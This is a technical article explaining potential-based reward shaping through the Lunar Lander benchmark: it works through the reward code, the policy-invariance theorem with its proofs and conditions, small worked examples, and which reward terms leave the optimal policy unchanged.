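# Potential-based shaping in the Lunar Lander reward, and when it leaves the optimal policy unchanged

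## The Lunar Lander task and its reward

Lunar Lander is a computer simulation of a spacecraft descending over uneven ground towards a landing pad. Researchers and students use it as a test problem for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Oleg Klimov created it for Gym, a collection of test problems that OpenAI released in 2016. The Farama Foundation, a non-profit, now maintains it in Gymnasium, Gym's successor.

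Klimov wrote the score by hand, and it rewards much more than landing. A program earns points for getting closer to the pad, slowing down, staying upright and touching the ground with its legs. These extra points make learning easier, but they can also change which behaviour scores best, so that a program learns to collect them and neglects the task. Potential-based shaping, which is extra reward of one exact form, provably cannot change which behaviour is best. Most of the Lunar Lander score appears to have this form, but whether it does depends on details of the code.

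### Reinforcement learning, with the lander as the example

The learning program, called the *agent*, pilots the lander. At each step the simulation gives the agent a description of the situation, the *state*, and the agent chooses an *action*, such as firing the main engine. The simulation then advances by a fiftieth of a second and returns a new state and a number, the *reward*. One attempt at a landing is an *episode*. It passes through states s_0, s_1, ..., s_T, where T is the number of steps.

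A *policy* is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each state. One example is "fire the main engine whenever the lander falls faster than some set speed, and otherwise do nothing", which is a poor policy because it never corrects a tilt. In practice the policy is usually a neural network that maps each state to an action, and learning means adjusting the network.

The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, which gives a single number for comparing policies. Most learning methods discount the return by multiplying the first reward by 1, the second by γ, the third by γ², and so on, where the *discount factor* γ is a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, 100 points that arrive 300 steps from now count for about 4.9 points. With γ = 1, they count in full. The discount factor is set in the agent's learning method, not in the simulation.

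An *optimal policy* is one with the highest average return over the task's randomness. There can be several if more than one policy achieves that average. Whether a policy is optimal depends on the reward and γ, so a designer who edits the reward may unintentionally make a different policy optimal.

Designers edit rewards because the reward that most directly reflects a task's goal is often too rare to learn from. Suppose Lunar Lander gave +100 for a landing, −100 for a crash and nothing else. An agent that starts by acting at random would crash nearly every time, and because every crash would score the same −100, it would learn very little about which actions were less bad. So the designer keeps this *base reward* and adds a *shaping reward* to guide learning along the way. A common method is to assign every state a number, its *potential* Φ, that expresses how promising the state is, and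 to reward the agent when the potential rises. Lunar Lander uses this method, or something close to it.

### What the agent observes, what it can do, and how an episode ends

The state consists of eight numbers. The simulator has its own units of length, in which the screen is 20 wide and about 13.3 high, but the agent receives rescaled values. The Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* page lists the conversion factors:

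| Observed number | One observed unit, in the simulator's units |
|---|---|
| x, horizontal position (pad at 0) | 10 lengths |
| y, vertical position (pad at 0) | 6.666 lengths |
| vx, horizontal velocity | 5 lengths per second |
| vy, vertical velocity | 7.5 lengths per second |
| angle (upright at 0) | 1 radian |
| angular velocity | 2.5 radians per second |
| left leg touches the ground | 0 or 1 |
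| right leg touches the ground | 0 or 1 |

According to Klimov's *lunar_lander.py*, the Python file that defines the task in Gym, each new episode has random ground heights with a flat stretch in the middle, between two flags at x = −0.2 and x = 0.2. The agent does not observe these heights. It also does not observe a fuel level, because fuel is unlimited.

The agent has four actions: do nothing, fire the left orientation engine, fire the main engine, or fire the right orientation engine. Each engine is either off or at full power. The Farama Foundation justifies this with Pontryagin's maximum principle, which implies that full throttle or no throttle is optimal in this type of problem. A second version of the task accepts continuous throttle settings, but a running engine still gives at least half power. The engines are also noisy. Going by the constants in the code, the main engine's thrust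 varies randomly at each step between half and one and a half times its average.

Every episode begins with the lander at the top centre of the screen, at a height of y ≈ 1.41. The code applies a random force, with horizontal and vertical components each between −1000 and 1000, and runs one step with the engines off. This produces s_0, the first state the agent receives. The force acts for only a fiftieth of a second and, given the lander's mass, produces a starting velocity of at most about 0.8 sideways and a little over 0.5 up or down, in observed units. Users can add wind and turbulence, which are off by default.

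An episode can *terminate*, meaning that an event in the task ends it, in three ways:

- The lander crashes: its body, as opposed to its legs, touches the ground.
- It leaves the screen sideways, when x reaches 1 or −1. The code has no such check for height, so a lander may fly out of the top of the screen and carry on.
- It comes to rest. The test is whether Box2D, the physics engine underneath, has put the lander to sleep, which it does with bodies that have stopped moving. The place does not matter. A lander that settles on a slope well away from the flags has come to rest just as much as one on the pad.

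If none of this happens within 1,000 steps, or 20 simulated seconds, a wrapper around the task's own code stops the episode. This is called *truncation*. Gym's introductory documentation describes an older version of the interface, in which a single "done" signal could mean a crash, a success or a timeout. The Farama Foundation's *v0.25.0 Release notes* describe the change that made the simulation report termination and truncation separately.

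An episode counts as a solution if its undiscounted rewards add up to at least 200. People use this threshold to compare agents, and an agent receives no extra reward for reaching it.

### The reward as the code computes it

At every step the code first works out the potential of the state the lander has just reached:

Φ = −100·√(x² + y²) − 100·√(vx² + vy²) − 100·|angle| + 10·(left leg) + 10·(right leg)

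The first three terms penalise distance from the pad, speed and tilt, respectively, and each leg on the ground adds 10. Φ uses all eight observed numbers except angular velocity. A motionless, upright lander at the starting height has Φ ≈ −141. The random push usually lowers this, to about −240 at worst. A lander standing upright on both legs at the centre of the pad has Φ ≈ +20.

The code then subtracts the potential of the previous state, which it has kept in memory, and charges for fuel. For an ordinary step from state s to state s', the reward is

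Φ(s') − Φ(s) − 0.30·m − 0.03·p

where m is the power of the main engine and p that of a side engine. Both are 0 or 1 in the four-action version. With continuous throttles they can take values in between, so that the main engine at half power costs 0.15 a step. A comment in *lunar_lander.py* puts the fuel bill of a landing by the simple hand-written autopilot that comes with the task at about 30 points. Since the code has already stored Φ(s_0) by the time the agent takes over, even the agent's first action earns a proper difference.

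An upright lander directly above the pad at y = 0.5, falling at vy = −0.3, has Φ = −50 − 30 = −80. If the agent does nothing, gravity brings the lander slightly closer to the pad, which gains about 0.7 points, but also speeds it up, which loses about 2.7, so the reward is roughly −2. If the agent fires the main engine at average thrust, the lander still gets closer but slows down, and the reward after the fuel charge of 0.3 is a little over +2. At this point in the descent, the change in speed affects the reward much more than the change in distance, and the fuel charge is smaller than either effect.

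The code rewards the lander for getting closer to the pad, and it gives 10 points for a leg only on the step when that leg touches down. If the leg lifts off again, the code takes the points back. Klimov's comment beside the formula explains that losing contact after a landing should be penalized. The Farama Foundation's documentation is easy to misread on this point, because it lists the reward as higher "the closer" the lander is to the pad, and as "increased by 10 points for each leg" in contact with the ground. Taken literally, this would let a lander sit on the pad and collect 20 points at every step.

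The first term uses a scaled distance, not a physical one. The code divides horizontal position by half the width of the screen and vertical position by half its height. Because the screen is wider than it is tall, the penalty is larger for vertical distance. A lander five lengths to the side of the pad has x = 0.5 and a penalty of 50, while one five lengths above it has y = 0.75 and a penalty of 75. For speed, the penalty is larger in the horizontal direction, because the code multiplies velocities by the same half-width and half-height before dividing by the 50 steps per second. Drifting sideways at three lengths per second lowers the potential by 60 points, and falling at the same rate lowers it by 40. The angle in the angle term does not reset after a full turn, so a lander that has looped once and is upright again has an angle of 2π and a penalty of 628.

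All of this applies only while the episode is running. On a step that terminates it, the code throws away the reward it has just computed, fuel charge included, and puts a fixed number in its place:

| What the step leads to | Reward for that step |
|---|---|
| The body touches the ground, or \|x\| reaches 1 | −100 |
| The lander comes to rest, on the pad or not | +100 |
| Anything else | Φ(s') − Φ(s) − 0.30·m − 0.03·p |

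When the 1,000-step limit cuts off an episode, the last step keeps its ordinary reward because the limit is outside the code that replaces the reward.

For years the documentation described this rule wrongly. The Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* pages for version 2 of the task and for the stable release of version 3 call the ±100 an "additional reward", which suggests that the agent receives it on top of the usual difference. In the development edition, the Foundation has corrected this to "replaced (not added to)". The version 2 code already replaced the reward, using the plain assignments `reward = -100` and `reward = +100`. The two readings can differ by several points or more on a single step, and this matters for the theory because leaving out the final difference is one of the ways the reward fails to match the theorem.

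The Farama Foundation also distributes *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a version for agents that pursue several objectives at once. It keeps the parts of the reward separate, as a list of four numbers: the ±100 for the outcome, the shaping reward, the main engine's fuel and the side engines' fuel.

### Versions of the task

The state in Klimov's first version, v0, did not include whether the lander's legs were touching the ground. Version 1 added the two leg contacts to the state and the 10 points for each to the reward. It also rescaled the reward around the 200-point mark and made the initial push stronger. Version 2 added accounting for energy spent, and a later release of version 2 added optional wind and turbulence.

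The comment at the head of Klimov's file gives an early description of the reward, and Plangym, a library with a faster variant of the task, reproduces it. According to the comment, moving from the top of the screen to a standstill on the pad earns 100 to 140 points. The distance term alone yields about 140 points for a descent from y ≈ 1.41. Stopping the initial motion and putting both legs on the ground add more, so with the formula above the total rise in Φ is closer to 160 points for a gentle start and 260 for a rough one.

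The current version, v3, dates from October 2024. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* (2026) attribute the new version number to two bug fixes. The old code did not fully destroy the simulated world between episodes, so runs with identical settings sometimes came out differently, and it did not draw fresh wind for each episode. The version history on the task's page also lists wider nominal bounds for the observed positions, velocities and angles. Neither list includes a change to the reward, so the formulas in the version 2 file should hold for v3 too.

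An independent translation supports this. *gmgn 0.4.3*, a Rust library of reinforcement-learning tasks whose developers describe its lander as a mirror of Gymnasium's v3, has the same potential and weights, the same fuel penalties and rescaling, and the same replacement of the final reward. It differs from Klimov's file in one case. The Python code of version 2 checks for rest after it checks for a crash, so a lander that crashed and came to rest on the same step would get +100, whereas the Rust code would give −100. This should almost never happen, because a body that has just hit the ground is hardly ever at rest.

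## Why a difference of potentials leaves the best policy unchanged

A designer adds a shaping reward to make the agent learn faster, but still wants it to learn a policy that is optimal under the base reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping reward that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. One of their aims was to explain why some earlier agents had learned to collect bonuses instead of finishing the task.

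Write R(s, a, s') for the base reward on a step where the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s'. The shaping reward to add is

F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where Φ is the potential and γ the agent's own discount factor. The theorem is that every policy that is optimal for R + F is also optimal for R, and the other way round. This property is called *policy invariance*. It holds for any base reward and for any *dynamics*, meaning the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next. Φ does not even have to be sensible. A potential that grew with distance from the pad would mislead a learner for a while, but the optimal policies would be the same ones.

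### A lander with three states

The theorem can be checked by hand on a lander task with three states, High, Low and Down. Episodes start in High and end in Down. From High, the agent can descend to Low for no reward or drop straight to Down, a hard landing worth 4 points. From Low, it can land gently for 10 points or climb back to High for no reward. With γ = 0.9, descending and then landing gently has a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9, dropping has a return of 4, and moving between High and Low forever has a return of 0.

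Now give the states the potentials Φ(High) = −20, Φ(Low) = −10 and Φ(Down) = 0.

| Step | Base reward | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High to Low | 0 | 0.9 × (−10) + 20 = 11 | 11 |
| Low to Down | 10 | 0 + 10 = 10 | 20 |
| High to Down | 4 | 0 + 20 = 20 | 24 |
| Low to High | 0 | 0.9 × (−20) + 10 = −8 | −8 |

Descending and landing now returns 11 + 0.9 × 20 = 29. Dropping returns 24. Going up and down forever earns 11, −8, 11, −8 and so on, for a discounted return of 20. All three returns have risen by 20, which is −Φ(High).

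The shaping reward for the first step favors the wrong action here. It is 20 for dropping and only 11 for descending, so an agent that looked one step ahead would drop. The guarantee applies to whole episodes, in which later shaping rewards cancel this difference.

### The cancelling sum

To see why the shift is always the same, add up the shaping rewards along an episode s_0, s_1, ..., s_T, each with its discount:

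[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + ... + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))]

The first bracket adds γΦ(s_1) and the second takes it away again. The second adds γ²Φ(s_2) and the third takes that away. Every potential between the two ends cancels, and what remains is the *boundary term*:

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares potential-based shaping with potential energy in physics. The work that gravity does on a body depends only on where the body starts and finishes, not on the route between them.

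The agent has no influence over s_0, so −Φ(s_0) is a constant. The other term, γ^T Φ(s_T), could depend on what the agent does. If the task goes on forever and Φ is bounded, this term shrinks to zero as T grows. If the episode ends, designers usually set the potential of the end state to zero, as for Down. Either way, the shaped return is the old return minus Φ(s_0).

The cancellation happens in every episode, whatever the random outcomes, so it also holds for the average over episodes. If the starting state is random, as in Lunar Lander, shaping shifts each policy's average return by minus the average of Φ(s_0), which is the same for all policies.

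### The same result from the Bellman equation

A second proof works state by state. Let Q(s, a) be the average return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. An optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q in each state. These numbers satisfy the *Bellman equation*, which splits a return into the next reward and everything after it:

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γ max Q(s', a')]

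Here E is the average over the possible next states s', and the maximum is over the actions a' available there. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, gives the proof line by line. First subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then, inside the average, add γΦ(s') and subtract it again. Because Φ(s') is the same whichever a' the agent picks, the subtracted copy can go inside the maximum:

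Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s', a') − Φ(s'))]

The first three terms in the bracket are R + F, the shaped reward. The quantity Q − Φ appears on the left and again inside the maximum, so it satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped task. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, that equation has only one bounded solution. Writing Q' for the shaped task's values, this gives

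Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The number subtracted is the same for every action in s, so the best action doesn't change. In Low, landing was worth 10 and climbing was worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. With shaping they are worth 20 and 18.1, so landing is still worth 1.9 more. For a learner that stores its estimates of Q in a table, adding F has much the same effect as starting the table at Φ, as Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*.

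### Every policy keeps its rank

A trained neural network hardly ever reaches the optimum, so a guarantee about optimal policies alone would have little practical use. It would also need to ensure that a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is nearly optimal under the base reward.

The best policy stays the same because the shift is the same for every policy. Dropping is 5 points worse than descending and landing, both before and after shaping. Klassen's slides note that the identity Q' = Q − Φ holds for any fixed policy's values, not only the optimal policy's, and that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal.

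Conversely, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a change of reward adds the same constant k to the return of every trajectory from a state s only if the change is potential-based shaping with Φ(s) = −k. In the three-state task, k is 20.

Some reward changes keep the ranking of policies without adding a constant to all returns. For a task with known dynamics, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) lists every change that keeps the ranking, crediting the proof to Skalse and Abate. The list consists of potential-based shaping, multiplying all rewards by a positive number, *S'-redistribution*, and any combination of the three. *S'-redistribution* moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action while keeping their average. For example, if an engine misfired half the time,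 a designer could add 2 points for a misfire and subtract 2 for a normal burn without changing any policy's average return.

### What a loop earns

When γ = 1, the shaping rewards around a loop add up to Φ(s) − Φ(s) = 0, so an agent gains nothing from them by going in circles. It loses on the way out whatever it gained on the way in. People often explain the theorem this way, and *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides (Parr, 2024), gives this as the intuition for the undiscounted case.

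With γ below 1, a loop can earn a positive total of discounted shaping reward, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. In the three-state task, going from High to Low and back earns 11 + 0.9 × (−8) = 3.8 points. In general, a loop of n steps that starts and ends in s earns −(1 − γⁿ)Φ(s), which is positive whenever Φ(s) is negative. If the lander could hover in High, it would earn 2 points of shaping reward at every step.

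Yet looping gives no policy an advantage. Suppose the agent goes round once, then descends and lands. The loop earns 3.8 points, but it delays all later rewards by two steps, which multiplies their value by 0.81. The trip from High to Down always earns 20 points of shaping reward in total, and the delay reduces this to 16.2. Adding the 3.8 from the loop brings the shaping total back to 20. The delay also reduces the base reward for landing from 9 to 7.29, and the shaping reward doesn't offset that loss. The shaped return is 27.29 with the loop and 29 without it, so the loop lowers the return by 1.71 points, the same amount as under the base reward alone.

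With positive potentials the signs reverse: a loop costs shaping reward, and the delay gives it back.

### The conditions

Both proofs rely on conditions that are easy to overlook when writing a reward function.

- Φ depends on the state and nothing else. If it also depended on the action, the number subtracted from Q would differ between actions and could change which of them is highest. Speed and leg contact are fine, because they belong to the state. Later work extended the result to potentials that change over time, where the reward becomes γΦ_(t+1)(s') − Φ_t(s) and the sum still cancels. Potentials that depend on actions need more care. Bahrpeyma warns that an agent should use such advice when choosing its action, and not receive it as reward.
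- Φ is bounded, at least in tasks without an end. Otherwise γ^T Φ(s_T) may never die out.
- The γ in F is the γ the agent uses. If the designer writes some other number g in its place, each step pays an extra (g − γ)Φ(s'). These extras do not cancel, and their total depends on which states the policy visits.
- If γ = 1, there is an end state that the agent can never leave and that gives no further reward, its potential is zero, and every policy reaches it with probability 1. The three-state task would fail this test, because a policy can go up and down forever. Without discounting its shaping rewards would be 10, −10, 10, −10 and so on, and the total would never settle.

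Jenner and colleagues show that an unbounded potential can change the best policy, using a task whose states are the integers. The agent starts at 0, goes left or right, and can never turn back. Suppose a designer gives a bonus of 1 for the first step to the right and no other reward. This bonus favours going right, yet it equals γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for the potential that is 0 at the start and everywhere to the left, and 1/γⁿ at n steps to the right. With γ = 0.9, this potential passes 37,000 after 100 steps. It grows as fast as the discount shrinks, so the boundary term does not shrink to zero.

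Klassen's slides state the theorem for a finite set of states, whereas Lunar Lander has continuous positions and speeds. This difference matters little because the cancelling sum doesn't depend on the number of states, and Jenner and colleagues' version allows any set of states.

### Why no other form is safe everywhere

Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary, in the sense that any other change to the reward "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the task. For any bonus that lacks the form, there is some combination of dynamics and base reward for which the bonus makes the wrong policy optimal. People tend to overstate this result, which does not show that the bonus does harm in the task at hand.

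The reason is short enough to give in full for a bonus F(s, s') that depends only on the two states and pays nothing once the episode is over. If F has the form, with zero potential at the end, then a step from s straight to the end pays −Φ(s). That leaves only one candidate for the potential: Φ(s) = −F(s, end). If this candidate reproduces F on every step, F has the form. If it does not, there are two states s and s' for which

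F(s, s') + γF(s', end) ≠ F(s, end)

Going from s to the end through s' gives a different total bonus from going there directly. If the difference is d, we can construct a task in which the agent must choose between these two routes at s, and the total base reward is d/2 higher on the route with the smaller bonus. That route is optimal under the base reward, but adding the bonus makes the other route better by d/2.

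A bonus that depends on the action can also change the best policy, and the example is even simpler. Two actions might lead to the same state but carry different bonuses. If the base reward is higher for the action with the smaller bonus, but only by half the difference between the bonuses, then adding the bonuses makes the other action better.

Whether a given bonus changes the optimal policy therefore depends on the reward values. In the three-state lander, we can replace the potentials with a bonus of 1 point for every step from High to Low, with no penalty for climbing back. Going up and down forever then returns about 5.3, but descending and landing returns 10, so the optimal policy is unchanged. The result is different if we keep the same dynamics but make a gentle landing worth 4 points and a hard one 1. Without the bonus, descending and landing is still the best policy, with a return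 of 3.6. Adding the same bonus raises that return to 4.6, which is less than the 5.3 for never landing, so the optimal policy changes.

The 1999 proof of necessity assumes that nothing is known about the dynamics, so any state might follow any other. A designer usually knows more. For example, a lander cannot jump from the top of the screen to the pad in a fiftieth of a second. Jenner and colleagues proved that ruling out such jumps does not, in general, make other bonuses safe. In their version, the designer can declare any set of steps impossible, provided that where a state has two possible successors, different actions could lead to them. Bounded potential differences are still the only additions that preserve the optimal policies under all the remaining dynamics. Their proof covers discounted tasks that never end, and it treats a finished episode as staying in its final state forever.

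### Changes that are safe in one particular task

Lunar Lander has one set of dynamics and one base reward, so its designer does not need a bonus that is safe everywhere. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes preserve the optimal policies of a single task. They assume finitely many states and a γ strictly between 0 and 1. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as the old one if and only if there is a function Ψ on the states such that

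E[R₂(s, a, s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for exactly those actions that were optimal before. Ψ is the new value of each state, meaning the best average return from there, and the designer may choose it freely. The actions that used to be optimal must achieve this value, and all others must fall short of it, by any amount. Potential-based shaping is much stricter, since it leaves every shortfall at its old size.

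A fine of 5 points for dropping illustrates the extra freedom. The fine is not a potential difference, because the direct route from High to Down now earns 5 points less in bonus than the route through Low. It still passes the test, with Ψ(High) = 9, Ψ(Low) = 10 and Ψ(Down) = 0, and descending and landing is still the only optimal policy. The ranking of the other policies does change, because dropping now returns −1 and ranks below going up and down forever. An agent that never finds the optimum could therefore end up with a different second-best policy.

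To use this test, a designer has to know which actions are optimal in every state. That is easy with three states, but in Lunar Lander it would mean solving the task before writing its reward. Checking for a potential difference requires only the reward code and the agent's γ. A term that fails this check may or may not change the optimal policy, and the designer has to work out which.

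## Which terms of the Lunar Lander reward are potential differences

The Lunar Lander reward has six parts: distance, speed, tilt, leg contact, fuel and the final ±100. We can test them one at a time because potentials add up. If Φ₁ and Φ₂ are both functions of the state, then

[Φ₁(s') − Φ₁(s)] + [Φ₂(s') − Φ₂(s)] = (Φ₁ + Φ₂)(s') − (Φ₁ + Φ₂)(s)

so two terms that have the form separately also have it together. Multiplying a potential by a constant keeps the form as well, so the weights of 100 and 10 in the code make no difference to the answer. A designer could double the tilt penalty or delete it, and the rest would still be a difference of potentials.

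The theorem requires a shaping term of the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s), but the code adds the undiscounted difference Φ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward. The two are equal when γ = 1, which the calculations below assume.

| Term | Depends on | When the code pays it | Potential difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | x and y | when it changes | Yes |
| Speed | vx and vy | when it changes | Yes |
| Tilt | angle | when it changes | Yes |
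| Leg contact | the two contact flags | when it changes | Yes |
| Fuel | the action | on every step with an engine on | No |
| ±100 | how the episode ends | once, in place of the last ordinary reward | No |

The code stores the previous potential, but the reward doesn't depend on the lander's history, because the stored number is always the potential of the state the lander has just left. Storing it matters only when someone saves the simulation partway through and restores it later. Plangym saves the stored potential along with the positions and velocities. Without it, the first reward after a restore would include the difference between the potentials of two unrelated states.

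### Distance and speed

The distance term adds 100 points for each unit of observed distance the lander moves toward the pad and subtracts 100 for each unit it moves away. A lander that climbs from y = 0.5 to y = 0.8 directly above the pad loses 30 points, and it regains them when it descends to y = 0.5 again. Klimov wrote in the original comment that a lander moving away loses "reward back."

The speed term works the same way, but its effect on single steps can be misleading. A lander that starts at rest at the top of the screen and falls freely for half a second (25 steps) drops 1.25 lengths, which gains 19 points for distance, and reaches 5 lengths per second, which loses 67 points for speed. The total is −48, although the lander is closer to the pad.

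Now the agent fires the main engine until the lander stops. Going by the masses and forces in *lunar_lander.py*, the engine at average thrust slows the fall by about 7.5 lengths per second every second, net of gravity. The lander stops about 33 steps later, 1.67 lengths further down. Braking returns the 67 points for speed and adds 25 for distance. The shaping reward over the whole manoeuvre is 19 + 25 = 44 points, which is exactly the value of the distance covered. A slow descent over the same stretch, starting and ending at rest, also earns 44, though the fuel penalties and the timing of the points differ.

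### Tilt

The lander has to lean to steer sideways, and the tilt term reduces its reward as it does. The hand-written autopilot in Klimov's file limits its target angle to 0.4 radians, about 22 degrees. The lander loses 40 points by leaning that far and regains them when it straightens up.

Full turns are a special case because the angle does not reset. According to the manual of @box2d, a TypeScript port of Box2D, the physics engine stores a body's rotation in radians, and the number "may grow unbounded". The lander's code copies this number into both the observed angle and the potential without reducing it to a single turn, so the lander loses 628 points for a full loop.

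The tilt term is still a potential difference, even though a full turn loses the lander 628 points. The agent observes an angle of 0 before the turn and 2π after it, so these are different states, and a potential may assign them different values. Shaping rewards must sum to zero only when the lander returns to the same state, and after a full turn it has only returned to the same position on the screen. It would have to turn back the other way to recover the 628 points. If the code instead reduced every angle to the range from −π to π, the lander would lose 314 points in the first half of a turn and regain them in the second.

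The Farama Foundation lists a range of −2π to 2π for the observed angle in version 3. A lander that spins more than once in the same direction exceeds this range, and its potential keeps falling by 628 points per turn.

### Leg contact

Each leg's contact flag adds 10 to the potential while the leg is on the ground. If a leg touches the ground, stays there for a second step, bounces off and then settles, its rewards are +10, 0, −10 and +10, followed by zeros. The total is 10, the same as for a leg that settles at the first touch, so bouncing adds nothing to the total, however often it happens.

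The contact term is a potential difference only because the code rewards changes in contact. The Farama Foundation's list of rewards can be misread as giving a reward for every frame on the ground. That reward would depend on how long the lander stayed there, which a potential difference cannot do. The version history further down the same page gives the correct rule, which is +10 for making contact and −10 for then losing it.

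The contact flags can be wrong. The ground consists of straight segments, and the code clears a leg's flag whenever the leg's contact with any one segment ends. If a leg slides from one segment to the next and touches the new one before it leaves the old one, its flag drops to 0 and the agent loses 10 points, even though the leg is still on the ground. This error does not affect the form of the reward, because the potential uses the same flag that the agent observes and so is still a function of the state.

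### Fuel and the final ±100

The fuel penalty is not a potential difference. When γ = 1, potential differences add up to zero whenever the lander returns to the state it started from. The shaping rewards do this, but the fuel penalties do not, because a lander that hovers and returns to its starting state has still burned fuel. Gravity adds 0.2 lengths per second of downward speed at each step, and the main engine removes about 0.35 when it fires, so a hovering agent has to fire on about 57% of the steps and loses roughly 8.6 points a second.

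The fuel penalty can therefore change which policy is optimal, by design. Of two equally gentle landings at the same spot, the one that burns less fuel scores higher. Klimov changed the task itself when he began counting energy use in version 2, whereas reweighting a potential-based shaping term would only have changed the guidance the agent gets while learning.

The theorem requires the end state to have a potential of zero, so the ±100 does not qualify as a potential difference. Without that condition, we could define a potential that is 0 throughout the flight, +100 once the lander has come to rest and −100 after a crash. With γ = 1, the potential difference would then be +100 or −100 on the step that ends the episode and 0 on every other step, which matches the reward. A designer could describe any goal as shaping in this way, and the theorem would imply that the goal has no effect on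 which policy is best.

The base reward of Lunar Lander is therefore the fuel penalty and the ±100, and the shaping reward is the other four terms. The Farama Foundation's multi-objective version also separates the reward this way. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) also describes the ordinary reward as Φ(s_t) − Φ(s_(t−1)) minus a penalty for each engine in use. The paper uses a modified Lunar Lander to study how an agent works with an unfamiliar partner, with one controlling the main engine and the other the side engines. The side engines in this version run at 70% of full power, so their penalty is 0.021 per step instead of 0.03.

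### What a whole episode adds up to

The classification gives a short formula for the return. In an episode that terminates after T steps, the first T − 1 steps pay the ordinary reward, and the last pays only +100 or −100. Let C be the total fuel charge for the first T − 1 steps. The intermediate potentials cancel, so the undiscounted return is

**Φ(s_(T−1)) − Φ(s_0) − C ± 100**

The formula contains Φ(s_(T−1)), not Φ(s_T), because the ±100 reward replaces the final difference in Φ. If the 1,000-step limit ends the episode, the return is Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0) minus the fuel penalties for all 1,000 steps.

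In this example, a lander starts motionless at the top of the screen and comes to rest upright at the centre of the pad with both legs on the ground. Box2D puts a body to sleep only after it has stopped moving, so the lander already has its resting potential at s_(T−1). We can use Klimov's figure of about 30 points for the autopilot's fuel.

| Part of the return | At s_0 | At s_(T−1) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
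| Distance | −141 | 0 | +141 |
| Speed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tilt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leg contact | 0 | 20 | +20 |
| *All shaping* | *−141* | *+20* | *+161* |
| Coming to rest | | | +100 |
| Fuel | | | −30 |
| **Return** | | | **231** |

The true figure is about 3 points higher. Even without a random push, the code lets the lander fall for one step before the agent's first action, and the resulting slight downward speed puts Φ(s_0) nearer to −144.

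An older edition of the Farama Foundation's documentation repeats Klimov's estimate of 100 to 140 points for the descent. Adding 100 for coming to rest and 20 for the legs, and subtracting 30 for fuel, gives a rough range of 190 to 230. The calculated 231 is about at the top of that range.

Only 70 of the 231 points come from the base reward. The threshold of 200 for a solved episode therefore depends heavily on the shaping reward. An agent that received only the base reward could not get a return above 100. Removing or rescaling the potential requires changing the threshold as well.

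For a centred landing, the 200-point threshold works much like a time limit. A lander that starts and finishes at rest has to cancel all the downward speed that gravity gives it, whether the agent brakes early, late or in short bursts. Its total fuel penalty therefore depends mainly on how long it stays in the air, at about 8.6 points a second, the same rate as for hovering. A descent of three and a half seconds loses about 30 points, which agrees with Klimov's comment. Without fuel penalties, the landing in the table would score 261, so it can lose 61 points to fuel before it falls below 200, enough for about seven seconds in the air. This estimate assumes that the main engine points straight down and that the legs absorb none of the landing speed. The penalty is larger if the lander leans and smaller if it touches down firmly.

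A rougher random push at the start can raise the score. It can lower Φ(s_0) to about −240, and if the agent then makes the same centred landing, the shaping reward is 260 points. With the same fuel penalty, the return is 330, which is 99 points higher than from the easier start, because the agent earns points for stopping motion that it did not cause. In practice, cancelling the push takes some extra fuel, but the added penalty is far less than 99 points. A single episode above 200 is therefore weak evidence of a good policy. Comparisons between two agents should use the same set of starts or average over many episodes, so that differences in Φ(s_0) do not decide the result.

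### The same form in other benchmarks

Other benchmarks also reward changes in a quantity, but there the quantity is often the goal itself. In Bipedal Walker, a two-legged robot has to cross a stretch of uneven ground. *gmgn 0.4.3*, the Rust library that mirrors Gymnasium, includes a translation of this task as well. Its potential has two terms:

Φ = 130 · (horizontal position)/(scale factor) − 5 · |angle of the robot's body|

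The reward at each step is the change in Φ minus a penalty for using the motors, much as in Lunar Lander. If the robot falls or walks backwards past the start of the course, a reward of −100 replaces the ordinary one. Reaching the far end also ends the episode, but the final step gets the ordinary reward, with no bonus for finishing.

The forward term has to take the place of that bonus. According to the Farama Foundation's *Bipedal Walker* page, moving forward earns a total of over 300 points by the far end, and the task counts as solved at 300 points within 1,600 steps. Without the forward term, only the penalty for motor use and the −100 penalty for falling would remain, and the best policy would be to stay upright while using the motors as little as possible. Adding the term makes walking optimal, so it changes the best policy even though it is a difference of potentials.

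This is consistent with the theorem, which requires the potential to be zero at the end of an episode. Here, the final potential depends on how far the robot has walked. A robot that covers half the course and then falls keeps about 150 points for progress and loses 100 for the fall. Its score is about 50 before the penalty for motor use, which is more than a robot gets for standing safely at the start.

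Bipedal Walker also differs in what the agent can observe. The potential uses the robot's horizontal position, but the Farama Foundation notes that the state vector contains no coordinates. The sum still cancels because the potential is computed from the simulator's full state. The agent does observe its horizontal speed, which gives it a good idea of the next reward.

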